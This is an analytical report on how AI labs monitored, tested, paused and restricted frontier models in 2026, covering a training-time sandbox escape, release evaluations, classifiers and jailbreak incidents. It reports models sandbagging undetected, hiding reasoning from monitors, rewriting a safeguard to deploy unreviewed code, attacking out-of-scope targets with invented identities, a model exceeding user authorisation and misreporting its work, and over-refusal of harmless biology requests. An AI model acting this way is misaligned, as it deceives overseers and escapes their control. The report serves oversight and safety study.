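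Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, reports that the model was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the results mean that the absence of monitor alerts is weaker evidence of good behaviour in Astra than it was in Sol.

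### A second halt in September

OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first public notice.

On 20 September, another model gained limited access to the internet during training by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

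The monitoring worked much better than it had in July. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI built the new system with the July incident in mind. But the isolation failed because a configuration error gave a model a path to the internet, a month after OpenAI described a design in which no single compromise should open one.

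OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model, which it announced in November in *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets its own ID. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with a central service that the job may continue. Once a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the service refuses further requests, and output ends within 35 seconds. If the service fails, all output stops. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, and a safeguard placed there could easily be lost. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

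OpenAI's new rules are spread over many documents. The company has published the technical report it promised on the Hugging Face incident. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its monitoring, and *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its safeguards from training to release. *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, includes monitoring during training among its methods. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but the company had apparently not published the new version by early December. Until it does, readers must work out for themselves which of these practices are promises and which merely describe what the company does now.

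It is also unclear how much of the old structure remains. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central team for assessing severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each danger now reported to its head of safety.

### Anthropic's logging plan

Anthropic has set a target of 1 January 2027 for the central logging in its policy, a goal its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls "eyes on everything". AI would search those logs for theft, sabotage and tampering with training, including training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The plan covers employees as well as models, so it addresses secret misuse by insiders, which OpenAI's August account hardly discusses. But logs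 can prevent harm only if someone acts on them in time, and the public roadmap sets no response time to compare with OpenAI's 30 minutes.

The logging deadline may also be too late. Anthropic thought its models might automate research as soon as early 2027 and expected to have achieved most of its roadmap by then. It declared that it had met the automated-research threshold on 10 November, seven weeks before the logging was due. The October roadmap still listed the logging as a goal.

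OpenAI and Anthropic have described different rules for starting internal use. OpenAI says that Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that, under a goal in force until October, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow, and usually would allow, temporary internal use before the alignment audit was complete, with the audit to follow within "a reasonable period of time". Allowing use before the audit is complete gives staff a useful tool sooner and lets the company learn from real work, but it also gives the model access to the company's systems during the weeks when the company knows least about it.

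Anthropic has also stopped routinely running one check on training, a systematic search of a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. It stopped because the search found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable way to save effort if those reviews are good. But the search was meant to catch only conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result does not rule out subtler problems.

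OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, to protect them from theft. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether output comes from a particular set of weights, which would help detect a model that an intruder had altered. In May, Anthropic doubted that moving its work to networks with no outside connection was feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

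The tighter security in Google's framework should help prevent theft both before and after release, but the framework has little comparable to OpenAI's monitoring figures or Anthropic's plan for logs.

### When to pause and when to tell the public

The summer's events weaken the claim that one company cannot stop unless its rivals do too. OpenAI paused important work twice in three months without waiting for its rivals, and still released Astra in between. But these were short pauses to fix known faults, so they provide little evidence about the open-ended halt that Anthropic feared under its old policy. Anthropic still says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where its policy does not require one.

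Pausing training makes most sense when the training environment is unsafe, because every further run exposes the company to the same fault. Pausing does not protect weights that already exist. If the environment is sound but it is unclear how a larger model will behave, smaller runs under tight controls can provide evidence that a complete halt cannot. OpenAI's choice to stop the unsafe jobs, hold the largest run and continue smaller ones was therefore sensible if it judged correctly which jobs were safe, though the September escape is a reason to doubt that it always did.

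OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of deciding it could not rule out the Critical level, and 25 days before it confirmed the finding. An early warning can turn out to be wrong. METR accepts that keeping a model's abilities secret gives some protection, but also argues that people exposed to a risk deserve to know about it and what the company is doing to limit it. OpenAI's notice gave people much of that information without describing any flaw an attacker could use. The company has taken longer to report ordinary misbehaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of behaviour seen over the previous six months.

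### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can confirm few of these claims today, but an auditor with access could settle most of them.

| Claim | What outsiders can see now | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws | The released model, and flaws that OpenAI reports to software makers | Test Astra without its safeguards |
| OpenAI paused RL for two weeks | OpenAI's statements | Inspect records of jobs and computing use |
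| Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute monitored | OpenAI's estimate | Measure the computing used on a sample of jobs |
| Alerts arrive within 30 minutes | OpenAI's account of the September escape | Stage a breach without warning and time the response |
| New sandboxes keep models off the internet | The escape that OpenAI disclosed | Hire specialists to try to break out |
| Anthropic logs all critical development | Anthropic's own grading of its goal | Choose some recent work and look for it in the logs |

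Software makers can help check the first claim. During tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI said it was reporting them to V8's maintainers, who can judge for themselves whether the flaws are real.

Control Room should make later pauses easier to audit, because each research job now has an ID and the system records when it terminates a job. An auditor would also have to look for jobs that bypassed the system, as OpenAI says it continually does. METR has already studied agents inside four companies, so this depth of access is possible. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers could establish that an internal deployment had the required approval, but they would not judge whether approving it was wise, because Anthropic has limited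 the review to procedure.

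## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

After weeks of internal use, a company has to decide whether to release the model to customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes at length one such decision, about the first model the company had rated Critical for cyberattack.

### The threat and the ability

Testing starts with a description of how the harm would happen, because a test score means little until someone has said what a person could do with the ability. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves these descriptions. For Astra, the company considered two ways a disaster could happen. A malicious customer could use the model against well-defended systems, or the model could attack something on its own initiative while doing an ordinary job. Staff then worked through scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in to the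 international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, they asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs.

The next step is to test for the dangerous ability. OpenAI runs automated tests before release and sets a score for each in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or a long attack supervised by experts.

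In biology, OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. Astra got 56 per cent of 322 virology questions completely right, compared with an average of 22 per cent for human virologists and OpenAI's warning score of 31 per cent. Astra passed the warning score on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treated it as High for biology. The model fell short on all four tests for the Critical level, which concern the design of new biological threats. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI admits that it had trouble deciding what score should count as alarming. It relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so Astra's failure to reach those scores is only modest reassurance.

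The evidence on hacking was more direct. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results come close to what the Critical threshold describes, so the rating depended less on guesswork than the biology ratings did.

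### Conduct and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone wants it to, while conduct tests measure what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI ran most of its conduct tests without the product's outer safeguards, to see how the model itself behaved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, added a conduct test in which the model had to label data for a research project.

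| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
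| Falsified research labels (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

These figures support OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. Britain's AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. Its methods included writing malicious code for a public software project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

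On 28 September the institute published a study in which Astra carried out unprompted attacks in simulations at significantly higher rates than Sol, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Sol had done far worse than Astra in the test where OpenAI planted the target, but it did better in the exercise the institute designed. Someone who saw only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

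Testers also attack the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters. Four private firms looked for ways round Astra's protections and found none severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own staff found new ways to get the model to help write attacks, and the company added defences against these methods. The staff had an advantage over customers because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

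SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, sent requests that it thought the model should refuse. Astra refused 83 per cent of them, up from 66 per cent for Sol. It also refused nearly 5 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 1 per cent for Sol, and these refusals hinder biologists. Astra still answered about one in six of the worrying requests, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

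### Who signs

OpenAI's staff put the results into two internal reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The safeguards report must estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and for Astra it judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also commits the company to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges.

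At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, whereas OpenAI's leaders can overrule their advisers. Doing so would leave evidence inside the company, because OpenAI promises to record the advisers' decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Outsiders can't request that summary, so they would probably learn of a disagreement only if an insider disclosed it.

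Labs often express their judgement of residual risk in words. In July 2026, Anthropic argued for releasing Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale and which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. Such comparisons save a lot of repeated work, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain.

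### How a test can mislead

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not get the model to show it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. For example, Astra scored 63 per cent on OpenAI's 60-question test of unwritten laboratory know-how, well below the experts' 80. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90, above that of the experts.

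Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with Sol's 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's experts let the model run for more than a day with up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel), it succeeded. The two groups used different targets, which may explain some of the difference in their results. Still, a company with only Irregular's result might have placed Astra below the Critical level.

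A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. Following instructions is different from deciding to cheat, but Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it disliked, Transformer reported at the launch.

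Other tests fail because they are too easy. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's skill. Some of the score may also come from memory. In one task Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. OpenAI has retired several older hacking tests because recent models had reached the top scores, and is considering the same for two of its four biology tests at the High level.

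Conduct tests can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Counting such remarks understates the problem, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and not always verbalised, and reported in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that this model voiced its awareness significantly more than earlier ones. In an October 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests, which put Claude Haiku 4.5 in lurid situations where it could commit blackmail or attempt murder. The model had often recognised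 these situations as tests.

OpenAI built a test using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, then had the new model take that step with simulated tools. Astra was flagged for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, Astra found a safeguard that stopped it from deploying unreviewed code and rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

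Astra wrote that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still drew about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so its written suspicions do not explain its better record, though unwritten ones might. OpenAI also showed another model the real and simulated versions side by side, and that model mistook the simulation for the real version 42.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced that mistake 50 per cent of the time.

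Bad behaviour in a simulation can matter even if the model knew that nothing was real. The AI Security Institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then attacked real targets. The institute is still studying whether Astra would make the same mistake.

Finally, testers run out of time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. The institute could not finish testing how well monitors catch the model misbehaving during long tasks. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical. On 9 September, six days after customers began using the model, the company improved the system card by explaining more fully that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability.

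### What a clean result is worth

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Sol and Astra on a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. How much Astra's result proves depends on how many times the testers ran the test.

Suppose a company runs 300 independent trials and sees no harmful outcome. If the true chance of harm in each use is p, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300. A model that causes harm in 1 per cent of uses would therefore pass the test about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so statisticians put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm at about 1 per cent. For n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

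At that bound, a million similar uses would cause 10,000 harmful outcomes. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 10,000. To lower the bound to ten harmful outcomes per million uses, the company would need 300,000 clean trials.

The same calculation applies to OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, and none of Astra's 54,218 tasks was flagged at that level. The upper bound is therefore 3/54,218, or about 55 cases in a million similar tasks. This assumes that the monitor would have detected every case. If it detected only half, the bound would double to about 110 in a million. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less useful information than Sol's did.

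The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. The scenarios that Haiku 4.5 recognised were many variants of three basic stories, and 300 variants of three stories provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. The rule does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose requests at random. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can use it repeatedly.

*LessWrong*'s review of the launch, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and rejects any broad claim that a model is aligned if the claim depends on counts from everyday tasks. This seems right for rare, high-stakes cases, which such tasks hardly test. The counts still have a narrower use, since a company that sells a coding assistant needs to know how often the assistant will delete somebody's files.

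A company with 300 clean trials therefore needs more evidence before it can decide whether to release the model. It needs to know how bad the harmful outcome would be, because 10,000 misdirected emails and 10,000 successful break-ins would justify different decisions. It needs people to search deliberately for failures, as well as trials that sample ordinary use. It also needs to measure how often its other safeguards would catch a failure. If they stopped 99 per cent of harmful outcomes, 10,000 would fall to 100, provided the safeguards did not tend to fail in the same cases as the model.

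A limited first release can reveal some failures that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model, which the company withdrew from its staff and later brought back, had failed in ways its pre-release tests did not capture. A small release lets a company observe more real use while it can still withdraw the model, but it is suitable only for studying harms that are small or reversible, not for learning how often biological attacks succeed.

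### The argument from marginal risk

A company may concede that its model could help an attacker but still argue for releasing it because the attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. On this view, withholding the model would protect almost nobody and would deprive doctors, programmers and network defenders of a useful tool. OpenAI adds that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the total danger when a rival's model is poorly protected. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, it considers what other companies have released and what is publicly known about their safeguards.

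But every company can reason this way about the others. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of having a usable hole in its safeguards. An attacker needs only one hole. With one model on the market, the chance that a hole exists is 10 per cent. With four it is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent, and with five it is about 41 per cent. The fifth company can truthfully say that it added less risk than the first, yet the overall risk has roughly quadrupled without anyone deciding to accept the increase.

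In practice, models often share the same holes, which makes the later releases less harmful than in this example. But the argument has a second weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. When one company follows a careless rival, it gives another company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's capability thresholds for biology avoid this by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Its separate clause about rivals' releases uses a baseline that shifts with those releases, but it includes conditions meant to stop a race to the bottom.

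Anthropic's case against pausing while competitors continue is related, but it is a prediction about competition that could be true even of a model that adds a great deal of risk. A company that uses marginal risk to defend a particular release should have to show that another model is available to the same attackers, offers comparable help and has safeguards that are no harder to get past. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any case that relies heavily on marginal risk. This is sensible because people with less stake in the launch check the claim, though they still rely on evidence the company gathered.

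### The release OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had released less than four weeks earlier. The company had been aiming for an October launch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. AFP and the Journal called it a cancellation, which fits better with OpenAI's statement that it would concentrate on making future models safer.

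The new model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was also more willing to go beyond what the user had authorised and less honest with the user about what it had done. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the tests showed high levels of what OpenAI regarded as deception.

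Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A model has to persist through obstacles to be much use on long tasks, but one that has learned to do so may treat a refusal of permission as another obstacle. If this is right, the training that made the model attractive to customers also caused the fault, and other companies building long-running agents should expect the same problem.

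OpenAI's decision to hold back the release coincided with its 11-day halt in training after the September escape. The halt concerned the safety of the training environment, but the decision was based on the behaviour of a model that was nearly ready to sell. The best-known part of OpenAI's rules did not cover that decision, because the thresholds in its framework describe what a model can do and don't include honesty. Behaviour still matters indirectly. OpenAI calls a model's own alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour, so a model that behaves worse weakens the argument that it is safe to release.

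This is good evidence that poor conduct results can stop a launch at OpenAI, even the day before its annual developer conference. It is much weaker evidence about where the company sets its bar. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no scores in that statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than Sol, which OpenAI had already released, or only worse than GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's unfavourable study of GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day, and that model stayed on sale. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has since listed a safety addendum for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company apparently did not abandon every 6.1 model.

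## Limiting who gets the model and what it will do

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers. A company with a risky model can also sell it only to customers it has checked, or sell it to everyone and block some uses. Anthropic does both, selling Mythos to approved organisations and Fable to the public with some uses blocked. How much these protections improve safety depends on how each one fails and whether they tend to fail together.

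### Refusals and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding refusals during post-training. This training changes the weights, so the protection works wherever the model runs and requires no extra computation per answer. But the model learns from examples, and an attacker can look for wordings the examples did not cover, such as putting the request in the past tense. The model also fails to refuse a dangerous request when nothing in it looks suspicious.

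Classifiers are smaller AI systems that add a separate check by inspecting the request and the answer, and they can stop the main model from responding. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If a classifier was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Switching to a weaker model helps honest users more than a refusal would, without giving dishonest users more help than they could get from a model Anthropic already sold.

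Many requests are close to the line between harmless and harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, a more serious one unlocks a particular harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

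Anthropic filtered biology requests especially broadly. It launched Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent biology requests to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often. Fable could now interpret a patient's laboratory results, but it still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists gained little.

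The hacking filters also block less than before. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. For Fable 5.2, released in November, it reported a further fall of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If both figures applied to the same work, about 16 per cent of the original blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

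Customers will welcome fewer blocks, but the fall could mean that a filter has become more accurate or just more lenient. Part of the first fall happened because Anthropic changed its rules to let Fable look for flaws in software, though not write programs that exploit them. The company says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. In its scaling policy, it also promises not to weaken its protections against known biological weapons over time. To check either statement, an outsider would need to know what share of harmful requests each version missed when testers used the same attacks on both.

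Anthropic concealed one of Fable 5's safeguards from the people it affected. For some requests about developing AI, the company made the answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, without warning users or switching models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

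Secrecy makes a filter harder to probe, because an attacker who sees no block gets no feedback. But a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model or the safeguard caused it, and neither can an outside evaluator trying to measure the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticised the measure as a covert safeguard. Anthropic also limited some AI-research skills when training the 5.2 models, and disclosed that it had done so.

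### What a second filter adds

Suppose a company has one filter that misses 5 per cent of harmful requests and another that misses 10 per cent, and it blocks a request if either one flags it. Of 10,000 harmful requests, 500 get past the first filter. If the two filters' misses are independent, the second misses 10 per cent of those 500, so 50 get through, a combined miss rate of 0.5 per cent.

Two filters may well have the same weak spots, particularly if the company trained them on similar examples. If the second filter misses every request that the first one missed, all 500 get through, the miss rate is still 5 per cent, and the second filter has only added false alarms. The benefit of the second filter therefore depends on how often it misses requests *that have already got past the first*. A company can measure this directly, but a reader can't work it out from two separate miss rates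 in a system card.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter misses 0.5 per cent of attempts, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63). If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Filters are therefore much more useful when the company also watches for repeated attempts, though someone who can keep opening new accounts can largely get around this.

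These safeguards also block innocent users. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless requests will stop a million out of every billion. A second filter with the same error rate could raise that to two million. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrived along with a billion harmless ones, and the filters caught all but 50 of the harmful ones. Even with only a million false alarms, fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful, so a company that closed accounts at the first block would mostly be punishing honest customers.

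### Checking who is asking

A filter can use only the conversation as evidence, and a professional security tester may send exactly the same request as an attacker. To address this, labs that offer trusted access check the customer first and then relax the filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models block most security work, and describes three levels of access for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms.

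| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

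Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that tests other companies' defences needs evidence of its work, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and it can withdraw access at any time.

These checks establish who someone is and what they have done before, but they are weak evidence of what that person will do next. Attackers also have reason to steal an honest tester's account. Anthropic tries to make theft harder by requiring multi-factor authentication and limiting how long access keys last, though it relies on organisations to vouch for some of their own security.

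The checks may also shut out people with a good reason to use the model. A small charity that defends hospitals may lack the paperwork of a large consultancy. The lowest level of access, at least, seems quick to obtain. A researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under an earlier version of the programme. By then, OpenAI had restricted its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders.

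Anthropic runs a similar programme for the life sciences, developed with the US government. In September it had enrolled only the first participants, but by November it was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Vetting customers does not help when the attacker is someone other than the customer. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working for an honest user. Simula pointed to results in Anthropic's system card showing that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking these attacks. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection.

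### Monitoring and bug bounties

A customer can split an attack into steps that each look innocent, or spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic says that distillers use thousands of fake accounts. To find such patterns, a company has to keep records and compare them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time a person looks at the data, and not to train new models on it.

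By September, Anthropic had partly given way to customers' objections to data retention. It was building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. Banks and hospitals have understandable reasons for wanting this. But in June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described retention as part of the company's defence against jailbreaks, so the company has given up some of that defence for the time being.

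The new system also leaves any human review to the customer by default. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It works less well for catching a dishonest customer, which would be reviewing its own conduct, although Anthropic's automated monitoring would still run. Help Net Security reported in November that the system was in private testing with firms including Salesforce and Stripe.

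Monitoring usually catches misuse after it has begun. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in the safeguards before criminals find them. Testers in Fable 5's pre-launch bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One of Anthropic's partners also tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests and found that Fable complied with none of the requests.

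These results are better evidence about known methods than about new ones. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first period of testing. That is probably the most informative result, because a skilled team got further in less time. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

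### Withdrawing Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a smaller weakness almost immediately. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and issued its June order three days after the launch. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

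Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It then gave the task in the Amazon report to other models, and every one it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration was not dangerous, and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. The comparison doesn't show whether officials had reason to fear that the technique would unlock something worse, and outsiders can't judge this because the officials' letter gave no details of their concern.

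To get the model back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags ordinary customers' harmless requests more often during routine programming. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

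The dispute was hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. But that criterion is another form of marginal risk and has the same weakness, because a jailbreak of Fable would be rated less severe each time a rival released a strong model with poor safeguards.

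### Releasing in stages

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of text. In February it published a small version and withheld the full one because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers some time to study the model's text and work on ways to detect it, but it could limit access only until someone else built an equivalent model. Two graduate students released their own replica of the full model in August, before OpenAI released the original.

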